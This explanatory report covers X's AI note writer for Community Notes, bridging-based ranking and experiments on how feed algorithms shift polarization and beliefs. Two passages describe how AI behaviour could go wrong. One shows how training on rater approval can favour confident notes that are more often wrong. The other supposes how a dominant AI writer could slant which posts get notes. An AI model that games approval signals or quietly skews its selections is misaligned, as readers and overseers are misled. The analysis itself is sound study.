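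X's defense is that the same rules apply to everyone. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer runs outside the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface, and must pass the same entry tests and earn the same quotas as any other writer. Anyone can copy the code, and X's scoring software treats the Community Writer's notes like all others.

DiResta and Indicator's staff object that X has more money and better access than unpaid outsiders. Few of them could afford to draft notes for 240,000 posts a month to get 3,600 Helpful ones. Unlike X, which can pay itself, they would also have to pay for Grok or for access to posts on X, which often contain the best evidence.

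The success-based quotas make an early lead grow. A note that arrives first has more time to collect ratings, which helps it become Helpful. That raises the writer's hit rate and quota, and eventually gives the writer access to the larger feeds, where posts appear sooner. In June, the Community Writer submitted the first AI note on 95% of the posts where it and another AI writer both had a surviving note.

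Outsiders also can't easily copy the way X trained CN Grok on Community Notes data. According to Miller and colleagues, X forbids developers to use its interface or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model. When both of the Community Writer's models produce an acceptable note, the software submits the one from CN Grok.

X's claim about equal rules therefore seems mostly true, but it doesn't answer the objection. A rival with the same code would still lack CN Grok and a comparable budget. X could partly fix this by giving proven outside writers free use of Grok and its search tools. That would also make the program less fragile, since more than half of new Helpful notes would disappear if X switched off its own accounts.

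### What raters still control

Miller and colleagues call human contributors "the core and ultimate authority" of Community Notes. Raters can veto any note. CJR (the *Columbia Journalism Review*) describes two AI drafts that they rejected. One, from 2025, said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and the other called him a private citizen. But a veto only prevents a note from being officially displayed. One false AI note about a video of the No Kings protests spread as a screenshot, although raters had never approved it.

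Raters can reject notes, but an AI that writes most of them has more power because it decides which notes raters vote on. Suppose ten misleading posts are circulating, five that help each party, and raters would approve an accurate note on any of them. If the main AI writer covers four posts that help one party and one that helps the other, raters will approve all five notes. Readers will then get the impression that one party lies four times as often as the other, even though the raters voted honestly and the notes are all true.

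There is no evidence that X has slanted its notes this way. Doing so would be difficult because users' requests help determine which posts enter the feeds, people can write notes on anything the AI ignores, and outsiders can search the public data for a political pattern in the notes X submits. But the data doesn't include the roughly 200,000 drafts that the software discarded in June, so an outsider who found a pattern would struggle to tell where it came from.

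Among posts that had a Helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That may often be right, but it also means that people could vote only on AI-written versions of the correction for those posts.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). This lets contributors fix a note that has the right facts but the wrong emphasis. Previously, they could only reject it or write their own.

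### Training on approval

The Community Writer uses past approval to choose posts, train its drafting model and filter the drafts, and uses new ratings to decide what to delete. The main exception is the screenshot check, which compares the note with its evidence. As with any quality signal, software that optimizes for approval may learn to write notes that earn it without being accurate.

If raters open the sources and understand the subject, approval should track accuracy closely, because accurate notes are the easiest to get approved. The two can diverge when raters judge by appearances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software can write in two styles. Cautious notes, which explain what remains uncertain, are wrong 2% of the time and approved 10% of the time. Confident notes that cite a famous news outlet are wrong 8% of the time and approved 15% of the time. Training on approval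 favors the confident style, although it is wrong four times as often. This can happen even when raters are honest and careful, if most of them can't spot the errors.

In Li and Bakker's data, raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human ones with good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to find them argumentative or biased. Among the more critical ratings, about the same share called the note incorrect (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones). Raters' approval can't show how accurate the notes are, although better sources probably make a note more accurate, and the AI notes' sources also had higher independent reliability ratings. Medical experts have reviewed the accuracy of vaccine notes, but only those written before X admitted AI writers. X could have experts check a random sample of Helpful AI notes in the same way, and repeat the check as it retrains its models.

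Optimizing for approval also affects which subjects get notes. An AI writer that specializes in scams and has a 20% hit rate can submit 500 notes a day. One that covers highly partisan election claims and has a 4% hit rate can submit only 12 a day, and it can use only the smallest feed because the others require 5%. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes building an AI writer for political misinformation and expects it to get a low helpfulness rating.

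The pressure may be mild for politics in general. R Street found that 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects became Helpful, compared with 18.0% of AI notes overall and 5.7% of people's political notes. The pressure is much stronger for claims like the Los Angeles vote-count rumor, where every correction failed. A model that learned from that episode would avoid the next such rumor, even if it could find the facts.

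### Facts that bots can't reach

DiResta reports that the AI note writer she built often couldn't find official explanations because state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, as do social networks. An election official may have explained an incident on Facebook, where any voter can read the post but the software can't. The software can't use the explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it on a page that allows bots.

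Many websites block bots for good reasons, such as preventing overload or stopping AI companies from taking their work. But blocking may leave AI note writers without the most direct source on an election rumor when it is spreading fastest. Election officials are also too busy on election day to answer every video that claims to prove fraud. In 2020 the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did some of this work for them by running a Rumor Control page. A similar page that openly lets in AI note writers would cost little compared with building the software.

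### Human writers after Grok

Community Notes still needs people because they can read those blocked pages, call an election office, or recognize a local joke. Miller and colleagues found that 30% of posts with Helpful notes in June had no AI note, and that people often do best on fast-moving subjects.

New note writers are giving up sooner than they used to. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still contributing about a year later. The figure fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half.

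Grok may have contributed to the decline, because asking a chatbot takes seconds, while a note takes work and will probably never appear. But Grok began answering fact-checking questions in X's replies around March 2025, and the retention rate had begun to fall by early 2025, when Grok had been answering for a few months at most. The share of notes that became Helpful had been falling since May 2024. X was also opening the program to new countries during this period, and the people who joined later may have been less committed from the start.

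Comparing users' questions to Grok with Community Notes doesn't show whether Grok is replacing notes that people would have written, either. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts users asked Grok about had no note, not even a proposed one. Grok may be handling posts that note writers would have ignored, or people may have stopped writing notes on those posts because Grok had already answered.

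AI note writers may have had a clearer effect, though mainly on which notes succeed. R Street found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout its study, with no obvious decline as AI output grew. But fewer of their notes were rated Helpful. If X published 100 Helpful notes a day just before AI writers arrived, the 86% increase would bring the total to 186 a year later. X's six accounts wrote about 55% of those, or 102, which leaves 84 for everyone else. Some of the 84 came from other AI writers, so Helpful notes by people must have fallen by at least 16% or so. Readers still got far more corrections than before, but the increase was smaller than the number of AI notes.

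Some human notes may have lost out to an AI note that arrived first, but it's less clear whether this drives people away. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new writers whose first note narrowly passed the 0.40 threshold with those whose first note narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar apart from the result, so a difference in what they did next would show the effect of success. They found no clear sign that getting a first note published makes people write more. Miller and colleagues suggest that rating notes that are later published may keep volunteers interested, but they have not tested this.

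X could test the effect on writers by delaying its AI notes for a few hours on a random selection of posts and counting the human notes that appear. If people write many more notes on those posts than on others, the Community Writer is displacing human writers. During the test, some misleading posts would be corrected more slowly.

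## Can agreement between opposing groups be used to rank a whole feed?

Community Notes uses agreement between opposing groups only to choose corrections. Bridging-based ranking, which Aviv Ovadya and the computer scientist Luke Thorburn advocate, would use it to order the posts themselves. According to *Bridging Systems* (Thorburn, 2024), bridging aims to build "mutual understanding and trust across divides". This goal differs from accuracy, though the two may overlap.

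### Paying for division

Ovadya's Belfer Center report treats ranking as a system of rewards, and people adjust their behavior to earn more of them. In 2012, for example, YouTube switched its main target from views to watch time, which encouraged people to make longer videos.

Engagement-based ranking rewards division because people react strongly to threats. Most of us take notice when someone says an enemy is endangering our families, whether or not it is true. The ranker counts that reaction as a sign of a good post and shows the post to more people, so other writers copy it. Someone who writes carefully about the same subject gets less attention and has a reason to stop. Ovadya acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much division this kind of ranking causes, partly because platforms release so little data.

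A newest-first feed would stop the ranker from magnifying these reactions, but people would still have them. Ovadya notes that messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which show messages in time order, have had many of the same problems in Kenya, India and Brazil. He wants the ranker to counteract them. Given two articles about immigration, it would rank the one that helps each side understand the other above the one that leaves readers ranting. This doesn't mean filling people's feeds with their opponents' posts, which some research suggests can increase polarization.

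### Averages, products and minimums

Suppose a platform's users belong to two groups of equal size. The table shows three invented posts, the share of each group that approves of them, and three ways to combine those shares into a score.

| Post | First group | Second group | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 25% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
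| C | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Post A ranks above post B by average approval, but below it by the product or the minimum of the groups' approval, because A has little support in the second group.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing platforms that use these rules. Polis, which helped shape Taiwan's policy on ridesharing, lets people vote on each other's statements and scores each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the groups it finds. Remesh, which the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group.

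The product rule ranks post C first because strong support in the first group makes up for weaker support in the second. But the minimum rule ranks post B first because it counts only the support from whichever group is less enthusiastic about each post.

As in the Community Notes example, neither score depends on group size, so a majority can't push a post to the top just by being larger.

### Where the approval rates come from

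The simplest source of data on agreement is people's actual votes. In a 2023 article for Nieman Lab, Thorburn and Ovadya wrote that Facebook and X had already used the core logic of bridging, but not in their main feeds. Facebook used it to rank comments, and X uses it for notes.

A main feed is harder because it shows each post mostly to people likely to enjoy it. Suppose 980 people from the first group see post A, but only 20 from the second do. If five of those 20 approve, the second group's true approval rate could be from about 10% to 50%, and at the top of that range A would beat B under the product rule. The 20 may also be unusual members of their group. A platform could show each new post to a random sample from both groups, but it would have to fill part of everyone's feed with posts they may not want, and wait for the votes.

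AI can avoid the wait by predicting the votes before anyone has read a post. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranker that did this. The ranker used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post. A post had to score at least 3 with both parties, and the lower of its two scores counted. These scores are the model's predictions, and they may rest on stereotypes of Republicans and Democrats. The team didn't systematically check them, which a platform could do by comparing them with real votes.

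AI can also score a post for traits that seem to help people get along, without predicting anyone's approval. Two of the team's rankers used Google's Perspective software, which rates text for compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar traits. Its newer models were trained on people's ratings of 11,973 comments. This method doesn't require sorting people into political groups, which makes it easier to use in other countries, but it doesn't measure agreement. A thoughtful, polite post about abortion may get an excellent score even if one side hates it. Trait scores can also measure the wrong thing. The team dropped a score for "nuance" after finding that it mostly reflected comment length.

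### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far on rankers of this kind. They tested five rankers. Three came from a competition for new designs, chosen with the help of expert judges, and two were their own. Participants installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, although some rankers started a month later than others. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order.

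They measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The table gives the changes in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with traits such as curiosity and compassion | Too small to rule out chance |
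| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered those with insults or moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both parties would value | Too small to rule out chance |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, often with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal doubting immigration | Too small to rule out chance |
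| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| **All five together** | | **−0.027** |

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. On a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the rankers reversed about two and a half years of growth. The gap shrank because people felt cooler toward their own party as well as warmer toward the other.

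Participants spent about 19 seconds more a day on X, 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed. The result still matters to companies because it shows that a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Diverse Approval, however, reduced the time people spent on X.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the difference. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and news is often unpleasant to read.

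The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They didn't improve knowledge of the news either. In each survey, the researchers showed people five recent headlines, two of them altered to be false, and asked which were true. Even people whose feeds contained extra news did no better. This result doesn't support the hope that a better ranker will make people better informed, although many participants may have heard about the biggest stories elsewhere.

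Only Diverse Approval ranked posts by predicted agreement between the parties, and on its own it didn't clearly reduce polarization. The experiment was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another, so Diverse Approval may be as good as the rest. But the clearest results came from a ranker that scored posts on tone and one that used ratings of news outlets. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for changing the feed than for using agreement to do it.

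### How far to trust the result

The sample was unusual. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 completed the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people with altered feeds dropped out more often than the control group, so dropout probably didn't cause the effect. But it makes it harder to know whether the result applies to everyone else.

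A bigger concern is that the fall in polarization could be due to chance. The team planned to test ten main outcomes. If the rankers affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result passing the usual test of significance. The fall in polarization passed that test, but not the stricter one that the rise in time on X passed. The result is more credible because the team had announced in advance that it would pool the five rankers, and because the estimates for all five were in the same direction. Two earlier experiments also found falls in polarization, of 2.1 degrees and about 1 degree.

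The team expects a platform that adopted such a ranker to see larger effects. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary of the results, gives three reasons, one of which is that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Someone who barely qualified for the study saw the new ranking only about 30% of the time. If the effect grew in proportion to exposure, it would be about 0.09 standard deviations for such a person if they saw the new ranking all the time, which is three times as large but still small.

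The other two reasons involve people influencing each other. Less polarized people share less polarizing posts, so each change in one person's feed may improve other people's. Politicians and journalists might also write differently if the ranker stopped rewarding divisive posts. An experiment on 9,386 scattered people can't measure that effect, because politicians wouldn't change a speech for so few people. If a whole platform switched, some writers would probably become more constructive, while others would learn to sound polite or post more inoffensive content, such as pet photos.

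Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tried to include some of these indirect effects by simulating a platform whose users were LLMs that could post, repost and follow each other. They tested six changes, including bridging algorithms, and found only modest improvements and sometimes worse outcomes. This is weak evidence because LLMs may behave differently from people, but it is a reason not to assume that the indirect effects will be large.

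Some members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, which will let users of the social network Bluesky choose feeds like these. It should show whether people keep using such a feed when they have a choice. It will be less useful for measuring the effect on writers, who will still be writing for people who use other feeds. A large platform could test that effect by changing the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen countries, then comparing what politicians and journalists post there a year later with what their counterparts post in the other countries.

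### Recipes beat abortion

A feed ranker has to compare posts on unrelated topics, such as a post about abortion and a recipe, which Community Notes never has to do. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined the effects of ranking by agreement between opposing groups, known as bridging, using 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

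In a made-up example, the best article about abortion wins approval from 60% of one side and 40% of the other, and multiplying the two gives a score of 0.24. A good recipe that 80% of each side likes scores 0.64, and even a mediocre one with 55% on each side scores 0.30. Readers will see recipes instead of articles about abortion, even though nobody at the company decided to hide those articles. This effect may also explain part of the gain in quality, if unreliable websites write more about divisive subjects.

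Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account. A platform could reserve some places in the feed for politics and use agreement only to choose which political posts fill them. Diverse Approval did roughly this by replacing political and social posts with others of the same kind, and adding more if such posts made up less than 15% of those it was ranking.

That keeps politics in the feed, but within politics, a post about road repairs will still tend to rank above one about abortion. Narrower categories would solve this, but then somebody would have to decide how much space abortion should get compared with roads. The platform could keep each topic's current share, but engagement-based ranking helped set those shares.

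### Agreement is not truth

Agreement is good evidence that a claim is true only if some of the people who agree had a reason to object. In the Eastgate example, suppose the mayor's supporters approve of a claim that embarrasses the mayor 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Approval from one supporter then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 40/10, or 4. The mayor's opponents like such claims, so they approve of 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Approval from one opponent multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or 1.125. If the claim starts at even odds and the two people judge it independently, approval from both makes it about 82% likely to be true.

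The water company's false reassurance is different because both sides want to believe it. If a person on either side would approve of such a statement 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, approval from both raises the probability that it is true only from 50% to about 56%. Agreement therefore ranks this statement above the embarrassing one, even though it is very weak evidence that the statement is true.

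In *Rescuing Counterspeech*, Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) propose applying bridging to replies to misinformation, which avoids part of this problem. They would look for replies that appeal both to people inclined to believe the false post and to people inclined to reject it. Winning over some believers is a harder test than pleasing only the skeptics. But the Los Angeles vote-count rumor showed that there may be no reply that appeals to both groups when one has a strong interest in the falsehood.

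A platform can also check accuracy separately and use agreement to choose among the posts that pass. Add News did the first step by picking outlets that two rating organizations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered highly reliable. But the platform would then inherit the checkers' mistakes, and someone would again have to decide what is true.

### People outside the divide

Suppose 5% of each party's supporters use wheelchairs, and someone posts that half the elevators in the city's subway are broken. All the wheelchair users approve of the post, and so do 20% of everyone else. Its approval rate is 24% in each party, so its score, the product of the two rates, is 0.06. A post about the local football team's victory, which 70% of each party likes, scores 0.49. Nobody objects to the elevator post, but it will rank far below the football post because the people who need it are a small part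 of both groups.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Boston Celtics and New York Knicks fans who approve of the same posts only when the posts are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. A bridging feed for these fans would be full of posts about him. In politics, such a feed could give moderates more space and leave people with stronger views without a voice.

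Rankers that score tone can harm minorities in a different way. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers are more likely to flag comments written in African American English and comments that describe encounters with racism. A ranker that demotes "toxic" posts may therefore demote a calm description of abuse.

Revel and colleagues borrow a remedy from the theory of elections, called justified representation. If a platform has n users and picks k comments to highlight, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of some comment must be represented. If the platform highlights twenty comments, a group needs 5% of users to qualify. Among the sets of comments that satisfy this rule, the platform picks the one with the highest total score, which can measure bridging, civility or engagement. In a test on comments about campus protests, the rule made the selection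 much more representative without making the conversation worse by other measures.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a group counts as represented if just one member approves of one highlighted comment. In the example above, a single wheelchair user who also likes football would satisfy the rule. Revel and colleagues respond that the usual methods for applying the rule don't produce such results. In their experiments, the rule increased the number of people who approved of at least one highlighted comment. But it suits a list that everyone sees, such as the comments under a news article, better than millions of personal feeds.

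Austin Clyde makes a broader objection in Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. He argues that pushing citizens toward consensus may interfere with the processes a democracy needs to find the best way forward. Women's suffrage, for example, divided people for decades before most accepted it. A strong bridging ranker might have placed posts supporting it far below posts everyone already liked.

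Ovadya accepts that heavy-handed bridging could stifle activism, and calls for research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict. He would let representative groups of citizens decide what a ranker should reward. He also argues that no ranker is neutral, since engagement-based ranking already favors some movements over others. This is a good argument against the view that leaving the feed alone is harmless, though it doesn't show that bridging would treat a just but unpopular cause any better.

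### Who picks the divide

The choice of groups determines which disagreements affect the ranking. Remesh's users usually choose the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, while Polis finds them automatically by clustering people who vote alike. Diverse Approval used Republicans and Democrats, but research on Community Notes found that people on the same political side may be deeply divided over whether to trust institutions.

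Adding more groups creates a different problem because, under the minimum rule, each new group can lower a post's score but never raise it. If a country has seven parties and the supporters of one reject nearly everything the others like, those supporters alone can give most of the feed a low score. The designer then has to decide whether they count as a group.

Blair and colleagues want to avoid relying on one fixed set of groups. Their method uses every other post to divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't. It then measures how well the post it is scoring bridges each of these splits. One version of the score for post x, given a split by post y, is:

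Score = 4 × (share of users who approve of both x and y) × (share who approve of x but not y)

Suppose 60% of users approve of post x, and y is a post in favor of gun control. If 30% approve of both and 30% approve only of x, the score is 4 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.36. If 55% approve of both and 5% approve only of x, the score is 4 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.11, because nearly everyone who approves of x also approves of y. The software repeats this with each of the other posts in place of y and averages the scores. Blair and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to taking every pair of people who approve of x and adding up how often they disagree about other posts.

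In tests on real votes, this method handled missing votes better than Polis's single set of groups did, which would matter on a feed where each person sees only a tiny fraction of the posts. It can also detect divides that no designer thought of, such as one between drivers and cyclists, as long as people post about them. But how much each divide counts still depends on the mix of posts. If nine in ten posts are about party politics, nine-tenths of the average will come from how people split over party politics.

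## Does changing the ranking change what people believe?

The largest early test found little support for the assumption behind proposals to rank information by quality, that people who see different posts will end up thinking differently. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Some people got a newest-first feed, some saw less from people who shared their politics, and some saw fewer reshared posts. None of these changes affected political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers. The newest-first feed did substantially change the political content people saw, and they used the platforms less.

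Ranking could affect several kinds of belief. In the Eastgate example, a post about the water might change whether a reader thinks there is lead in it (accuracy), whether she wants the city to repair the pipes before it cuts taxes (attitude), or how she feels about people who vote for the mayor (hostility). Experiments since 2020 suggest that a ranker can change one of these without changing the others.

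### Turning the algorithm on

The Meta researchers took the ranking algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave it to people who hadn't been using it. In the summer of 2023, 76% of the X users they recruited were on For You, the default feed, and 24% had chosen the newest-first Following feed. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people finished.

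The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who didn't switch. Every figure in the last column is small enough to be due to chance.

| Outcome | From newest-first to For You | From For You to newest-first |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
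| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| **All policy and news opinions combined** | **+0.12** | **+0.02** |
| Partisanship and hostility | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of conservatism on these questions to about the 55th. For example, 25% of the people who switched to For You considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed.

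The result for turning the algorithm on depends on only 1,206 participants, those who had started on the newest-first feed. Still, the combined effect would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. The group that started with the algorithm on was three times as large, so the experiment would probably have detected it if turning the algorithm off had moved opinions back by half as much.

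The accounts people followed help explain why the effect went only one way. X's algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, and those who switched to For You began following some of those activists. By the end, about 12% of the people who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Gauthier and colleagues then compared what each group would see in a newest-first feed and found that people who had tried For You would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Part of For You's influence therefore remains after someone leaves it, because they still follow accounts it led them to.

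This could also explain the Meta result. Most Facebook users in 2020 had spent years with an algorithm that suggested pages and people to follow, and a newest-first feed still showed them posts from the ones they had followed. An experiment that only removes the algorithm can't detect an effect that has already happened and doesn't wear off.

There are other possible explanations. People who choose a newest-first feed may react differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and the difference between the two switches remained, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Facebook's algorithm also showed less misinformation than usual during part of the Meta study, because the company had taken emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb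 misinformation, but do they?* that the study didn't account for these measures when it compared the algorithm with the newest-first feed.

X's algorithm made a fairly small difference to what people saw. Conservative posts made up 17% of the For You feed and 15% of the newest-first feed, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. Republicans' and independents' opinions seem to have shifted, while Democrats' hardly changed, although the sample was too small to be sure. The algorithm may therefore have strengthened opinions people already leaned toward, which is easier than converting opponents.

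The experiment also tested only one ranker in one summer, and X has rewritten its code since then. An owner's preferences may influence the ranking too, though an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing posts in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

These are all effects on attitudes. A person can start to care more about immigration than about health care without believing anything false. The experiment shows that ranking can change political opinions, but it doesn't show whether anyone became better or worse informed. A quality ranker that shows only true posts could have the same kind of effect by choosing which subjects those posts are about.

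### Hostility

Switching X's whole algorithm on or off had no effect on hostility, but moving particular posts up or down changed it. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to find posts in people's For You feeds that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them down for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler, according to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms shift polarization*. About 74% of participants noticed no difference.

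The two results are compatible. Gauthier and colleagues compared two complete feeds, which differed in many ways and may both have contained plenty of hostility. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much hostile content people saw, which seemed most likely to matter. A platform that wants to reduce hostility should probably do the same, because a general change to the feed may not reduce the hostile content in it.

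Small shifts in people's views may reach millions without continuing to grow. Tech Policy Press argues that shifts of two degrees add up to a substantial tilt when millions of people experience them for months or years. But over six months, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by only about 1.5 degrees. Its rankers were different and didn't reach people's phones, but its results show no sign that the effect builds up month after month.

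People can also come to see each other as more hostile. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky by William Brady and colleagues. They built three feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X's does. The second showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity," moved down toxic posts and posts from people who posted constantly, and moved up constructive conversation.

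Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People using the engagement feed came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party. Participants answered separate questions about how their party felt about the other party and how they felt themselves, and the reported increase is in their answers about their party. A Democrat can conclude that other Democrats despise Republicans without coming to dislike Republicans more.

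Changing the ranking can affect how accurately people judge others' feelings. People who used the engagement feed underestimated how strongly others disapproved of toxic posts, while the diversified feed made estimates more accurate. People who think everyone else tolerates abuse may be less willing to object to it.

After the election, people with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This is encouraging for platforms, but Bluesky's users lean left, and the participants had agreed to log in twice a day, which many ordinary users don't do.

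### Why the feed shows people what they dislike

Engagement does not always mean approval, so ranking by engagement can show people posts they disagree with. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that X often does this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in each person's two feeds. Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to be promoted to For You than posts that matched them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

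The likely reason is that people argue with posts they dislike. Replies were only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but they seem to have had a large influence on the ranking, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). X's weights, 5 for a reply to a stranger and 0.708 for a like, show how this can happen. If 6.8% of a person's interactions were replies to strangers and all the rest were likes, the replies would supply about a third of the points:

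(6.8 × 5) / (6.8 × 5 + 93.2 × 0.708) ≈ 34%

Replying "this is disgusting" to a post therefore prompts the software to show that person more posts like it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that left-leaning users are affected more. That fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that For You promotes conservative posts to both Democrats and Republicans, but Epstein and colleagues don't know the exact cause.

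X may have reduced the problem. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the company cut recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude after the results came out, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). If so, the study describes the feed as it was before that change.

Epstein and colleagues measured what people saw but didn't test whether it changed them. A conservative post in a liberal's feed might persuade her, have no effect, or make her angrier. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which seeing opposing views increased partisan hostility. Milli, Carroll and colleagues come closer to measuring the reaction in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In their audit, Twitter's ranking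 promoted angry posts about the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about it. But a feeling reported while reading a post may not last. Gauthier and colleagues found no increase in hostility after seven weeks.

Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values its user states. This would remove the mismatch between the feed and those values, though Epstein warns that it could also make the feed merely reflect the user's tastes. It wouldn't make the feed more accurate, since a false post can still match the user's values.

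### Accuracy

The best experimental evidence on accuracy comes from a miniature social media platform. In Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen's *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), nearly 500 people reacted to short posts arguing about political and social topics. The researchers used these reactions to build feeds with five ranking methods, then showed the feeds to about 1,000 new people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading.

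One method was personalized engagement ranking, another was bridging, and a third, "intelligence-based" ranking, promoted posts likely to change people's beliefs in ways that made the group more accurate. A group's average guess can be accurate even if its members' guesses aren't. Suppose that 50% of the homes in Eastgate have lead pipes, and two residents guess 30% and 70%. Each is wrong by 20 points, but their average is right. If a post persuades both to say 60%, each is wrong by only 10 points, but so is their average. A ranker designed to improve either individual or group accuracy may therefore reduce the other.

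Intelligence-based ranking seemed to improve both, mainly on topics with a factual answer, but the evidence was mixed. Like bridging, which was meant to increase consensus, it worked on some topics and not on others. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* reports that neither was better in every situation.

The result for engagement ranking was clearer. People tended to find its posts interesting, insightful and of high quality, but they ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than under any other method. This is a serious problem for platforms that hope to measure quality by asking users, because a reader who believes a false claim in a well-written post has no way of knowing it is false and will probably rate the post highly. Letting users choose their own ranker also requires care, because they may prefer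 one that misinforms them.

It is uncertain how much of this happens on a real platform. The participants read a few posts on topics the researchers had picked and reported their beliefs right afterwards. In ordinary use, the same posts would have competed with everything else participants saw that week, including corrections.

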